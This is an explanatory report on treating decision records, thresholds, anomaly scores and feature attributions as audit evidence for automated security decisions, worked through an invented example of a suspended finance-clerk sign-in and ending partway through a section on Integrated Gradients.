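# Explanations as audit evidence for automated security decisions

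## The decision, its record and what counts as evidence

An automated security decision is an action that software takes on a security question, such as blocking a sign-in, disconnecting a laptop from the network, closing an alert or passing it to a person. A decision to leave something alone also counts. Many security products base these decisions on a score from a machine-learning model, which comes without reasons. Explanations are attempts to supply those reasons, and they range from just the condition that triggered the alarm to a list of numbers dividing the score among the model's inputs. They belong in the decision record, which is everything an organisation logs about one decision, including the inputs, the software versions, the action and the eventual outcome.

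Most of this happens in or around a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems and handles its security alerts. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, describe how SOCs usually divide the work. Junior analysts do the triage, deciding which alerts to investigate and which to close. A second tier investigates incidents, and a third does forensics and hunts for threats. Detection software turns raw data into alerts, and other software filters, ranks and groups them before anyone reads them. Both stages involve automated decisions. When software wrongly closes an alert, no user calls to report the mistake, as they would if it had wrongly suspended their session, and nobody can review the closure unless the organisation logged it.

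### One sign-in, step by step

In an invented example, two systems log the raw events. At 02:14 the identity service logs a successful sign-in to a finance clerk's account, with a device identifier and a network address. Over the next three minutes an application logs 144 calls, or requests for data, from that session.

Software then reduces the events to features, the measured inputs that a model accepts. The features here are the hour of the sign-in, whether the device is new to the account, and the number of calls per minute, which is 48. None of these means much without a comparison. The software can identify the device as new only because it keeps a list of old ones. Similarly, 48 calls a minute is alarming only when compared with a behavioural baseline, the record of normal activity, which shows that this clerk works days and usually makes about six calls a minute.

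The model uses the three features to compute an anomaly score, which measures how unusual the event is compared with earlier ones. The score is 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody has checked such scores against what really happened, so 0.77 can't be read as a 77 per cent chance of an intruder.

The software then compares the score with the organisation's threshold of 0.70. The score is higher, so at 02:17 the software suspends the session and opens an alert. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026), which concerns models that can defer a question as well as answer yes or no, recommends keeping thresholds outside the model and recording them as policy. This makes sense in the clerk's case, because the session would have continued with the same model and a threshold of 0.80. Whoever chose 0.70 is therefore partly responsible for the suspension.

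Last comes review. An analyst upholds the suspension or reverses it, and that verdict, together with whatever an investigation later establishes, completes the record.

Commercial identity services work similarly. Microsoft describes sign-in risk as the probability that a request does not come from the account's owner, and sorts it into low, medium and high. The same documentation also describes these levels as Microsoft's confidence that an unauthorised party knows the user's credentials. The two descriptions are not equivalent, because the real owner may sign in the day after a thief has learned the password. A customer who logs only "medium" has not recorded which meaning applies.

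### Two readers

The operator reads the record within minutes and decides whether to uphold or reverse the action. For the suspended session, the operator needs to see what behaviour set off the alarm, how far that behaviour departs from the clerk's habits and what to check next, which may just mean phoning the clerk. Whether explanations improve such decisions has to be tested in studies of working analysts.

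ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) define an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of obtaining objective evidence and judging how far it meets the audit criteria, which are the requirements the evidence is compared against. An auditor reviewing the suspension months later needs to know whether the system followed its rules and whether those rules were sound. If the rule was to suspend any session scoring 0.70 or more under an approved model version, one good record can show whether the system followed it. To judge whether 0.70 was a sensible threshold, the auditor needs the outcomes of many decisions, including sessions that scored 0.65 and were allowed to continue.

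The operator and the auditor also have access to different evidence. At 02:20 the operator can open the clerk's current baseline. By spring the software has updated that baseline many times, and the auditor can see the version used for the decision only if someone saved it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both situations in its principle of auditability for autonomous AI agents, which requires that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions during and after execution.

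Ordinary logs often fall short as audit evidence because engineers write them to keep systems running. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that when every component emits its own log stream, no single entry captures the whole decision. Its architecture produces one evidence record per decision, in a fixed format, and each component that enforces the decision adds a note of what it did.

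*Brain API* (2026) presents a control layer that selects among the capabilities open to an AI agent. It lists six questions that an auditor might ask after a decision, such as why the system rejected each alternative, and counts how many a reader can answer from the record alone. A reader could answer all six from the system's full decision record, but only two from the log of a conventional checker, which receives one proposal and admits or rejects it. The comparison somewhat favors the full record, since two of the six questions concern alternatives that the conventional checker never receives. A further test re-derived the system's choice from the record in ten decisions out of ten, by taking the top-ranked candidate that had passed the policy check. This shows that the record is internally consistent, but the test would also succeed if the ranking was wrong when the system recorded it.

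### What an auditor accepts as evidence

ISO defines audit evidence as records, statements of fact or other information that is relevant to the audit criteria and verifiable. Financial auditing standards add tests of quality and quantity. *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard from the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies, requires evidence to be appropriate, meaning relevant and reliable, and sufficient in quantity. XRB's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 500, Audit Evidence* (2026), New Zealand's edition of the international standard ISA 500, has the same tests with more commentary. Both standards concern financial statements, so applying them to a suspended session is an analogy, but it is a good one because both deal at length with information that a company produces about itself.

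Relevance is a logical connection between the information and the point at issue. Evidence that the new device contributed more to the 0.77 than anything else did is relevant to whether the model relied on inputs it was allowed to use, but not to whether the software applied the threshold correctly. To check the threshold, the auditor needs only the two numbers and the rule. XRB adds that relevance can depend on the direction of testing. An auditor who suspects that a company has overstated its debts can examine the debts on its books, but one who suspects missing debts must look at unpaid invoices instead. Similarly, records of suspended sessions can reveal wrongful suspensions but not missed intruders, such as the one who scored 0.55, so decisions not to act need records as well.

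The reliability of information depends on its source and how it was obtained. As rules of thumb, XRB treats written records made at the time as more reliable than later oral accounts, evidence the auditor obtains directly as more reliable than evidence the auditor infers, and independent sources as more reliable than internal ones, but it warns that all these rules have important exceptions. An explanation does well on the first rule if the software stores it when it acts. It does badly on independence because the organisation under audit produced it, quite possibly with the same software that took the decision. PCAOB requires the auditor to test the accuracy and completeness of company-produced information, or to test the controls over it.

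Two of the procedures in AS 1105 apply almost unchanged to automated decisions. Recalculation means checking the arithmetic, in this case that 144 calls in three minutes is 48 a minute and that 0.77 exceeds 0.70. Reperformance means independently repeating the procedure. For a model, this means replay, which is running the stored input through the stored model and settings to see whether the same decision results. Under the standard, asking the company's staff is never enough by itself to show that a control works. A language model's explanation of its own verdict resembles a staff member's answer, and deserves about as much weight until something else corroborates it.

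Risk scores bought from a vendor are awkward as audit evidence. Elastic's *Entra ID High Risk Sign-in*, which documents a detection rule based on Microsoft's risk levels, notes that Microsoft gives no specific details of how it calculates the risk. A customer can prove that "high" arrived at 02:16 and that its own software then suspended the session, but only the vendor knows why the level was high. An auditor who wants to rely on the level has to find other support for it, such as its track record in that organisation.

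Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence, but PCAOB cautions that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. Ten thousand feature attributions from an unsound method are no better than one. Under XRB's standard, the absence of information can also be evidence, for instance when management refuses to provide a statement the auditor has requested. A missing record for one suspension out of thousands may be an accident, but if records are missing for most of the suspensions that analysts later reversed, their absence is audit evidence.

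In August 2026 the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board proposed a revision of ISA 500 with a new definition of audit evidence for what IAASB (2026) calls "today's digital environment"; comments close on 15 December 2026. According to the summary in AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from Australia's standard-setter, auditors would have to evaluate the reliability of information, where they now only have to consider it. They would assess accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility as the circumstances require. The draft also treats information as audit evidence only once an auditor has applied audit procedures to it, so even a well-designed decision record would not count until then.

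### Logged facts, estimates and self-reports

The entries in a decision record differ in what they can support as evidence. Some are facts the software logged at the time. Others are estimates someone computed about the model. The rest are self-reports, statements the system produced about its own decision.

| Entry in the clerk's record | Kind | Claim it can support | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
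| Feature values, score of 0.77, threshold of 0.70, model version, time of suspension | Logged fact | The software took this action on these inputs under this rule | Compare with other logs, recalculate, replay |
| Feature attribution: how much each feature moved the score | Estimate | By this method, against this reference input, this feature mattered most | Recompute with access to the model, try another method |
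| Stated confidence, written rationale | Self-report | The system reported this | Compare with outcomes over many decisions, test whether the stated reasons drove the verdict |

The same number can be read as a record of the model's output or as a claim about the world. If the model returned 0.77, the log records that fact and replay can confirm it. Replay cannot show that the session was 77 per cent likely to be hostile. A detection label can also differ from the facts. Microsoft, for example, warns that its detection of abnormal session tokens has a higher than normal chance of false positives at the low and medium levels.

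Logged facts also have limits. The entry "new device: yes" shows that the software recorded the device as new, but the software may have failed to recognise an old laptop after a reinstallation.

Feature attributions cause the most confusion because they look like measurements, with values given to two or three decimal places. Those values depend on the choice of method, its settings, and the reference input it compares against. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) reports that when its research group applied SHAP and LIME, two widely used attribution methods, to food-security data from Madagascar's 23 regions, explanations for nearly identical inputs often differed. The ranking of the features also changed with the method. Both problems occurred even though the underlying models were highly accurate. Food-security data is very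 different from sign-in data, but the attribution methods are the same.

An outsider also cannot easily catch a bad attribution. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) analyses an auditor who sees only individual decisions and the explanation for each. These explanations hold only in a small region around their inputs, and the audit gets harder as that region shrinks. The paper concludes that such an audit is impossible in practice for models with many inputs, and that the auditor needs access to the model itself or even to its training data. The clerk's model has only three features, so it is easier to audit. In accounting, *Challenges for Leveraging Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Audit Procedures* (Gu, Duan and Vasarhelyi, 2025) similarly lists the verification of explanations and the variation between methods among the obstacles to using them.

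A model's reports about its own decisions can be informative, and some designs make them easier to test. For example, *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026) fixes the verdict before the model writes its explanation, then deletes the evidence the explanation cites and scores the input again.

Even a poor estimate, if it was displayed, is evidence of what the analyst saw. If the screen at 02:20 attributed the decision to the new device, an auditor judging whether the analyst acted reasonably needs that screen, whether or not the attribution was right. A better attribution computed in spring can't replace it, because the analyst didn't have it at the time.

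### Why security is a hard case

Few security alerts come from real attacks. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement at one large site where only about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. Suppose there are a million alerts at that rate, 100 of them real attacks, and a screening model catches 99 per cent of the attacks but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless alerts. It flags 99 attacks and 9,999 harmless alerts, so about one flag in a hundred is right. An operator reviewing a flagged alert will therefore usually be looking at one with an innocent explanation. Random sampling is also a problem for the auditor, because a sample of 100 alerts from that million would contain no attacks about 99 times in 100.

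Attackers adapt, so a threshold that works well this year may work poorly next year. An attacker who learned that 48 calls a minute helped to trigger the alarm would slow down, which means that an explanation useful to the operator is also useful to the intruder. Decisions are also fast. The software suspended the clerk's session three minutes after the sign-in, before anyone had read anything.

Paredes, Teze and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Domain-specific Explanations in AI-based Cybersecurity Systems*, start from traits like these, adding the mix of novice and expert users, the many data sources, pervasive uncertainty and the political side of the field. They derive five demands on explanations, which the clerk's case can illustrate:

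- Temporality-awareness (D1): the explanation takes account of when it holds. One computed at 02:17 may differ from one computed at 09:00, after the baseline has absorbed the night's activity.
- Abnormality-awareness (D2): it identifies which normal or abnormal situation occurred, such as 48 calls a minute from someone who usually makes six.
- Human-centredness (D3): people can understand it and interact with it, the clerk as well as the analyst.
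- Inconsistency-awareness (D4): it brings out conflicts in the data. Perhaps the equipment register has the laptop going to the clerk on Monday, while the sign-in service treats it as unknown.
- Uncertainty-awareness (D5): it deals openly with data and inferences that nobody can treat as certain.

The report then compares 17 existing approaches, including LIME and SHAP. None had any of the first four properties, and ten handled uncertainty in some form. The comparison dates from 2021. It classifies published methods by the report's own criteria and did not test them with working analysts. Most of the methods were also general-purpose tools that were not built for security. Record-keeping can partly make up for the missing properties. A list of SHAP values does not include the time, the baseline or a note of conflicting data, but an organisation can store all of these with it.

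## Recording what set off the alarm

The trigger of an automated decision is the exact condition that caused the alert or action, together with the values that met it. For the finance clerk's session, the condition was a score of at least 0.70, and the score was 0.77. The new device probably raised the score, and feature attributions are meant to estimate by how much. But it was not the trigger, because no rule in the software suspends a session just for coming from a new device. If the analyst's screen gives "new device" as the reason for the suspension, it is showing an interpretation, and an auditor will find no matching rule.

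Recording a trigger requires no estimation, because the software has just compared an observed value with a threshold and can log both. It also needs to log where the threshold came from, which is harder. Someone may have typed it into a settings page, or the software may have calculated it from last month's behaviour and recalculated it since.

### Rules, thresholds and percentiles

| Trigger | Example | What an auditor needs to check it |
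|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | New device and a sign-in between 22:00 and 06:00 | Rule version, both values, the list of known devices at that moment |
| Fixed threshold | Score of 0.70 or more | Unrounded score, threshold and its version, model version |
| Percentile of past behaviour | More calls per minute than in 99.5 per cent of minutes over the past 30 days | Percentile, dates, number of observations, any exclusions, resulting cut-off |
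| Extreme value threshold | A call rate that normal activity should exceed once in 1,000 observations | Chosen risk, fitted parameters, counts, threshold at that moment |
| Conformal p-value | p-value of 0.01 or less | Score, the comparison scores and their version, how many were at least as high, alert level |

Fixed rules and thresholds are the easiest to check because they stay the same until somebody edits them, but a rule about new devices depends on a list of known devices that may change daily. Rounding can also hide errors. A score logged as 0.70 against a threshold of 0.70 may have been 0.698, in which case the software should not have acted.

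A percentile trigger's cut-off can change over time. The cut-off for the clerk might be 25 calls a minute in January and 40 after a busy quarter-end. As long as the clerk's behaviour stays the same, the trigger flags about one minute in 200, whether or not anything is wrong.

Percentiles are also poor at judging very rare events. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017) point out in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* that past frequencies give an unprecedented event a probability of zero. Their method, SPOT, uses extreme value theory, which statisticians used to calculate how high Dutch dikes had to be after the 1953 North Sea flood. The theory's main result is that the extremes of most distributions follow one family of curves, so SPOT can estimate the chance of a very high value without knowing the distribution it came from.

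SPOT begins with about 1,000 observations and a high initial cut-off, t. It takes the amounts by which some observations exceed t, called peaks, and fits a curve to them with two parameters, a shape γ and a scale σ. The user chooses a risk q, the acceptable probability that a normal observation exceeds the alarm threshold z. With n observations and N peaks, the threshold is

z ≈ t + (σ/γ) × ((q × n / N)^(−γ) − 1)

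Suppose that 20 of 1,000 observations of the clerk's calls per minute exceed a cut-off of 20, and that the fit gives γ = 0.1 and σ = 4. With a risk of 0.001, z is about 34 calls a minute, so the clerk's 48 calls set off the alarm. With a risk of 0.00001, z is about 65 and they don't, but the alarm would also miss an intruder making 60 calls a minute. If the software takes one observation a minute, a risk of 0.001 would produce a false alarm for this one clerk about every two working days on average.

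SPOT's threshold, z, changes during operation. SPOT flags any observation above z and leaves it out of later fits, but it treats an observation between t and z as a new peak, refits the curve and recalculates z. The account's threshold may therefore be different by morning, so the record needs the value of z at 02:17 and the numbers used to calculate it. An attacker could exploit these updates by keeping call rates just below z for a while, which would tend to raise the threshold.

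SPOT assumes that normal behaviour doesn't change over time, which is doubtful for someone who works days and sleeps at night. Siffer and colleagues' variant, DSPOT, applies the method to the difference between each observation and a recent local average, so a record of a DSPOT alarm needs that average too.

### Conformal p-values

SPOT handles one measured quantity at a time. Conformal p-values work with any score, including one from a model nobody can interpret. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard method. The organisation sets aside a calibration set, which is the scores of benign sessions that it did not use to train the model. The p-value is the share of scores at least as anomalous as the new one, counting the new one itself. Low scores are anomalous in the paper, but high scores are anomalous for the clerk, so the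 record should state the direction.

Suppose the organisation has 999 benign calibration scores and four of them are 0.77 or higher. The p-value of the clerk's session is then (4 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.005. If the software alerts at 0.01 or below, it alerts on this session.

The method limits false alarms without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed. It does assume that the calibration sessions and a new benign session are exchangeable, meaning that every order of their 1,000 scores is equally likely. The new score then has a 1 per cent chance of being among the ten highest, which are the scores that produce a p-value of 0.01 or less. At 50,000 benign sessions a day, this gives up to about 500 expected false alarms. If there are also ten real intrusions that day and the software detects them all, about 98 per cent of the alerts are still false. The clerk's 0.005 is therefore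 not the probability that the session is benign.

Reducing false alarms requires more calibration data. With 999 calibration scores, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001. To get down to about five false alarms a day, the organisation would have to set its alert threshold at 0.0001, which requires at least 9,999 scores.

The 1 per cent limit also holds only on average over all the calibration sets an organisation might have collected. Bates and colleagues warn that users with "unlucky" sets can get systematically invalid results. About one in six sets of 999 independent scores would lead to more than 650 expected false alarms a day, and the excess would continue until somebody replaced the set. They propose adjusted p-values whose guarantee holds for a chosen share of users, such as 90 per cent, though this sometimes means detecting fewer outliers. An auditor can't judge any of this from the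 p-value alone and needs the calibration set, or at least its size, dates and version.

Exchangeability can fail without an attacker. At year-end, for example, the whole finance department may work at night. If 3 per cent of benign sessions then score as high as the top 1 per cent used to, the organisation gets 1,500 false alarms a day. Careless retraining is another risk. *ConfHit* (2026), which applies conformal methods to generative design, requires the scoring function to be trained independently of both the calibration data and the new case. A team that retrains its model on the calibration sessions violates this condition. The paper also mentions extensions for covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes, but these need a good estimate of the change.

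The guarantee covers only benign sessions, so it doesn't limit how many attacks are missed. An intruder who slows to six calls a minute may get an unremarkable p-value. One who was already active when the organisation collected its calibration set can do more damage. If six of the intruder's sessions, all scoring above 0.77, replaced six ordinary ones among the 999 supposedly benign sessions, the count of high scores would rise from four to ten, the p-value would become 0.011, and there would be no alert.

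Some systems adjust the cut-off to limit the share of false alarms among all alerts. Bates and colleagues prove that the common Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still limits this share on average when used with conformal p-values. The procedure ranks the p-values in a batch and derives the cut-off from the ranking. A p-value of 0.005 may cause an alert one day and not the next, depending on the other sessions in the batch, so the record also needs to include the batch's p-values.

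### What existing record formats include

Elastic's anomaly detection divides events into time buckets, typically of five minutes to an hour, and calculates how improbable each bucket's value is given past behaviour. The anomaly record, which Elastic's *Get records API* documents, contains the observed value, the typical value, the probability and two scores on a scale from 0 to 100. Since version 8.6 it can also include an explanation of the initial score. Elastic describes three impacts that can contribute to it:

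- Single-bucket impact comes from the improbability of the value in the current bucket.
- Multi-bucket impact comes from the combined deviations in the current bucket and the 11 before it.
- Anomaly characteristics impact comes from the length and size of the anomaly so far, compared with historical averages.

Multi-bucket impact means the software can raise an alarm over a bucket whose own value is normal. An analyst who sees only that value will think the alarm is a mistake.

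The explanation also gives the lower and upper bounds of a 95 per cent confidence interval. The typical value is the median of the values the model expects, and a separate field shows when the distribution has several peaks. That field is useful because a clerk who makes either no calls or twelve a minute could have a typical value of six without ever making six calls in a minute. Two yes-or-no fields show whether the score was reduced because the interval was wide or because the bucket contained fewer samples than expected, but they don't give the size of the reduction. Since Elastic also keeps its method of converting probabilities to scores proprietary, an auditor can't recalculate the score from the record.

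The documented record has no field for the alert threshold, the software version or the dates of the data behind the model. The threshold is set in a separate alert rule, and Elastic's *Generating alerts for anomaly detection jobs* gives its default as 75. The record does identify the job, the configured analysis that produced it, and Elastic's *Create an anomaly detection job* states that users cannot change a job's analysis configuration after creating it. Both the job and the software version can affect an event's score. In an Elastic example from before version 6.5, the same event scored 98 when a job analysed one airline's data alone and 35 when another job analysed it alongside data from many other airlines, so a threshold of 75 would have caught the event only in the first job.

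Microsoft Sentinel, a product that collects security logs and looks for threats in them, writes its detections to an Anomalies table. According to Microsoft, each row has a score, a detailed explanation of the detection, and the versions of the detection template and the rule's configuration. A status column shows whether the rule was in production or in "Flighting", or test mode, so an auditor can check whether a suspension relied on a rule that was still being tested.

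Sentinel has no named column for the threshold or for the baseline window, the period of past activity that the baseline covers. The columns for reasons and details hold free-form JSON data that might include both, but the column reference does not list their contents. The configuration version should make it possible to find the threshold if somebody kept a copy of that configuration. Microsoft's documentation gives separate training periods for many detections, such as 21 days for repeated failed logins, 14 for excessive downloads through one company's VPN and 7 for unusual activity in Exchange, its email system. Other Sentinel detections also compare a user with peers and with the whole organisation, so the user's own history is not enough to reconstruct the baseline. Microsoft discontinued two detections in March 2026 because of low-quality results. An organisation that acted on one of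 them should keep the old documentation along with the rows.

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is a shared format that lets products from different vendors describe security events in the same way. An alert in this format is called a Detection Finding and can contain one or more anomaly analyses. *Anomaly Analysis*, a reference page from the security data software maker Tenzir, lists three parts for each analysis. The analysis targets, such as the clerk's account, and the anomalies are required, but the baselines are only recommended. A record can therefore follow the format without including a baseline to compare an anomaly to.

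According to *Class*, lmodel's reference page for the anomaly object, the object must name the parameter, such as calls per minute, and include the observations. It should also give the type of analysis and the pattern, such as "RARE", "OFF_HOURS" or "SURGE". Tenzir's documentation lists the same four fields for the baseline object. Neither object has a dedicated field for a score, a threshold or a version. An auditor can't tell what period the baseline covers unless the individual observations carry dates.

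The surrounding Detection Finding fills some of the gaps. Tenzir lists optional fields for risk scores and confidence, and a recommended code for the outcome. "Access Revoked" would suit the clerk's suspended session, and the codes "Allowed" and "No Action" can represent decisions not to act. An object called `unmapped` holds anything the schema doesn't cover. An organisation could store its thresholds and baseline dates there, but other products would not be able to interpret them.

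### When the score changes after the alert

A record can contain the right fields and still mislead, because software may change a value after the decision. Elastic's anomaly scores, for example, rank each anomaly against the others in the job, and a score near 100 means that the anomaly is among the biggest so far. When a bigger one arrives, the software lowers the scores of the earlier ones. Elastic's *Anomaly score explanation* calls this renormalisation. By default, it can alter scores for 30 days or 100 buckets, whichever is longer.

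Suppose an organisation uses the default alert threshold of 75. On 3 March a server sends an unusual amount of data, the anomaly scores 82, and an operator disconnects the server from the network. A week later the same server sends far more, and the software lowers the 3 March score to 41. In May an auditor asks for every anomaly that scored 75 or more, and the one from 3 March is missing from the results. If the auditor finds it some other way, it will look as if the operator disconnected a server over a score far below the threshold.

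Scores can also rise. In an example from Elastic, a record's score began at 85.06 and later rose to 90.70. An anomaly's score could similarly rise from 72 to 78, and the auditor would then suspect the organisation of ignoring an alert that never existed.

Renormalisation helps operators who want to see the worst anomalies first, but it also confuses people. In *Anomaly score is changed after few days*, a thread on Elastic's forum, a user compares screenshots from 29 September and 5 October and asks whether the difference is a bug. The reply explains renormalisation and recommends the probability field to anyone who wants a number that stays the same.

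Elastic also documents a field for the original score. `initial_record_score` keeps the value calculated when the software processed the bucket, while `record_score` changes as new data arrives. Elastic no longer updates the page describing these fields, but its newer *Get anomaly detection job results for buckets* lists a similar pair for whole buckets, `initial_anomaly_score` and `anomaly_score`. An auditor should therefore search on the initial score, but the documented filter and default sorting for records both use `record_score`.

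Even the initial score may differ from the one that set off the alert. Users can choose to receive alerts on interim results, which the software calculates before a bucket is complete, and Elastic warns that these might disappear after full processing. An alert rule can also use the score of a single record, a whole bucket or an entity such as a user, and these are different numbers. The best evidence is the notification, which can include the score when it was sent and whether the result was interim. An organisation should save that score and the threshold where renormalisation can't change them.

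By default, Elastic deletes saved copies of a model once they are ten days older than the newest copy, and after the first day it keeps only one copy per day. Twenty days after an alert, the model that produced the original score is gone, even though the displayed score can still change. The software also updates the model continuously, and Elastic's *Troubleshooting machine learning anomaly detection and frequently asked questions* describes a trade-off between absorbing anomalous periods and failing to learn new normal behaviour. If the model absorbs an attack, a later model may treat the same activity as ordinary and so be a poor substitute for the one that raised the alarm.

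Decisions not to act leave even less of a record. The software stores the model's bounds for every bucket only if somebody switches that option on, and Elastic warns that it can add considerable overhead. Without the stored bounds, an auditor who wants to know why a bucket raised no alarm may not be able to tell which values would have counted as abnormal.

### The minimum entry for the clerk's session

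None of the three formats has dedicated fields for everything an auditor would need to check the clerk's suspension. The following entry would be enough to check the trigger if the organisation also keeps the model, baseline and approved policy that the entry refers to.

| Item | Entry for the clerk's session | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Time and time zone | 14 January, 02:17 UTC | The hour of sign-in is a feature, and 02:14 in London is mid-morning in Singapore |
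| Condition | Score of at least 0.70 | Distinguishes "at least" from "more than" |
| Score as first calculated | 0.77, stored unrounded | Later rescaling must not replace it |
| Threshold version | Access policy 7, in force since 1 November | Connects 0.70 to an approval |
| Model version and status | Version 4.2, production | Separates live rules from trials |
| Feature values | Sign-in at 02:14, new device, 48 calls a minute | Inputs for recalculating the score |
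| Baseline version and window | Version 212, 15 December to 13 January, usual rate of 6 calls a minute | Fixes what counted as normal |
| Action | Session suspended | Connects the trigger to its effect |

A session that scored 0.55 and continued needs the same entry, with "no action" in the last row.

Suppose the organisation had left out the baseline version and window. By spring the clerk has taken on new reporting work and usually makes 20 calls a minute. An auditor who runs the stored feature values against the current baseline gets a score of 0.64, which is below the threshold. The auditor can't tell whether the software made a mistake in January or only the baseline has changed. With the missing details, the auditor could retrieve the old baseline and get 0.77 again. The auditor might also notice that the window includes Christmas, when the office was quiet, and ask whether six calls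 a minute fairly represented the clerk's normal work.

Leaving out the threshold version causes a different problem. Suppose the organisation raised the threshold to 0.80 in February. If the January entry contains no threshold, the auditor may compare 0.77 with 0.80 and conclude that the software suspended the session against the rules. If the entry contains the number 0.70 but no version, the auditor can see that 0.77 exceeded the threshold, but not whether anyone approved 0.70 or an engineer set it for a test that night and forgot to change it back.

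## Recording how much each feature contributed

The trigger entry for the clerk's session shows that a score of 0.77 met a threshold of 0.70, but not why the model assigned that score. A feature attribution estimates how much each feature contributed to the score, usually by comparing the session with a reference input, such as an ordinary session.

### Dividing a score between two features

A simple model might have only two features, a new device (A) and a high call rate (B). It scores a session 0.01 when neither is present, 0.05 with A alone, 0.03 with B alone and 0.80 with both. Employees buy laptops and have busy days, so neither feature means much by itself. Together they raise the score by 0.79, and it isn't obvious how to divide that increase between them.

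The usual solution comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a joint payoff among the players of a cooperative game. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, give the formula for a model with d features:

contribution of i = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of the other features, including the empty group. |S| is the number of features in the group, and v(S) is the score when only those features are present. The second bracket is the change in the score when feature i is added to the group. The first bracket weights that change by the probability that exactly the members of S come before i when features are added one at a time in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the score from adding feature i, over all possible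 orders.

Two features can be added in only two orders. Adding A first raises the score from 0.01 to 0.05, an increase of 0.04. Adding it second raises the score from 0.03 to 0.80, an increase of 0.77. A's contribution is the average of the two, 0.405. B raises the score by 0.02 when added first and 0.75 when added second, so its contribution is 0.385. The two contributions sum to 0.79, which is the total increase from 0.01 to 0.80.

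Removing A, the new device, would lower the score from 0.80 to 0.03, a fall of 0.77, although its contribution is only 0.405. Removing B would lower the score by 0.75. These two falls sum to 1.52, almost twice the amount to be explained, because each includes the whole joint effect of the two features. Shapley's method splits that joint effect between them, so an analyst cannot tell from a contribution what would have happened without the feature. To find out, the organisation has to run the model again with the feature changed, and log the result separately.

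Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought several attribution methods into one framework called SHAP. They proved that Shapley values are the only set of contributions with three properties: the contributions add up to the model's output, absent features get zero, and a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature matters at least as much as before.

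The proof is a good argument for Shapley values, but it only applies once somebody has defined v(S), the score with some features absent. That definition requires a choice, because most models can't run with a feature missing, and a feature such as the hour of a sign-in always has a value. Campbell, Roder and colleagues (2021) point out in *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles* that the Shapley values for a single model are "far from unique" because they depend on such theoretical decisions and on the implementation.

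### What stands in for an absent feature

Sarpong and Commey describe three common definitions:

- Single reference: the software replaces each absent feature with its value in one reference input.
- Interventional: the software does the same with many reference inputs and averages the scores.
- Conditional: the software averages the scores of inputs that match the session on the features that are present.

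The interventional and conditional definitions agree when the features are independent, but otherwise they can give very different results. Suppose a model receives two inputs, "new device" and "missing certificate", but its score depends only on the first. In past data, every new device lacked a certificate and every known device had one. The interventional definition gives the certificate no credit, because changing it never changes the score. The conditional definition gives it half the credit, because a missing certificate indicates that the device is new.

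An auditor checking whether a model used a forbidden input needs the interventional result here, since the conditional one would wrongly indicate that the model used an input it ignored. However, the interventional definition requires running the model on combinations that never occur, such as a new device with a certificate. The model was not trained on such cases, so its scores for them may be meaningless. A dishonest developer can also exploit them to hide how a model behaves on real data.

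### How five methods obtain their numbers

Calculating Shapley values directly means finding the score for every group of features. Four features form 16 groups, and 30 form more than a billion. TreeSHAP avoids this for ensembles of decision trees, which combine the outputs of many small flowcharts. According to *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), TreeSHAP finds exact Shapley values in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

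TreeSHAP has two versions. In the path-dependent version, when a tree splits on an absent feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that took each one. If 2 per cent of training sessions came from new devices, and the branches for new and known devices lead to 0.80 and 0.05, the result is 0.065. The interventional version takes replacement values from a reference dataset instead. Both are exact, but their results differ when features are correlated, so a log entry of "exact TreeSHAP" is incomplete without the version. Sarpong and Commey recommend the interventional version as the default for tabular data.

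KernelSHAP works with any model. It switches groups of features off, fills the gaps with reference values and runs the model on each combination. It then fits a linear formula to the scores, whose coefficients are the features' contributions. The fit weights groups by size. With four features, for example, a group of one or three counts twice as much as a group of two. Lundberg and Lee proved that, with the right weights and every group included, the coefficients equal the Shapley values. In practice the software tries only a random sample of groups, so two runs can give different numbers. The usual way of filling the gaps also assumes that the features are independent.

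*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, which also fits a simple model to a complicated one. LIME generates variations of the input, runs the model on them, gives the most weight to those closest to the original and fits a linear formula with few terms. To make a feature "absent", it deletes words from text or replaces patches of an image with an average of the surrounding pixels. Lundberg and Lee note that LIME's weights are rules of thumb, so its contributions may not add up to the score. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the sources of uncertainty in LIME's procedure. One source is the random choice of variations, since a different set can lead to a different formula.

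Integrated Gradients is for models with smooth outputs, such as neural networks. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) defines it as follows. The software moves in a straight line from the reference input x′ to the actual input x. At each step it measures the gradient, which is how fast the output F changes when a feature changes slightly. It then adds up the gradients along the way:

contribution of i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

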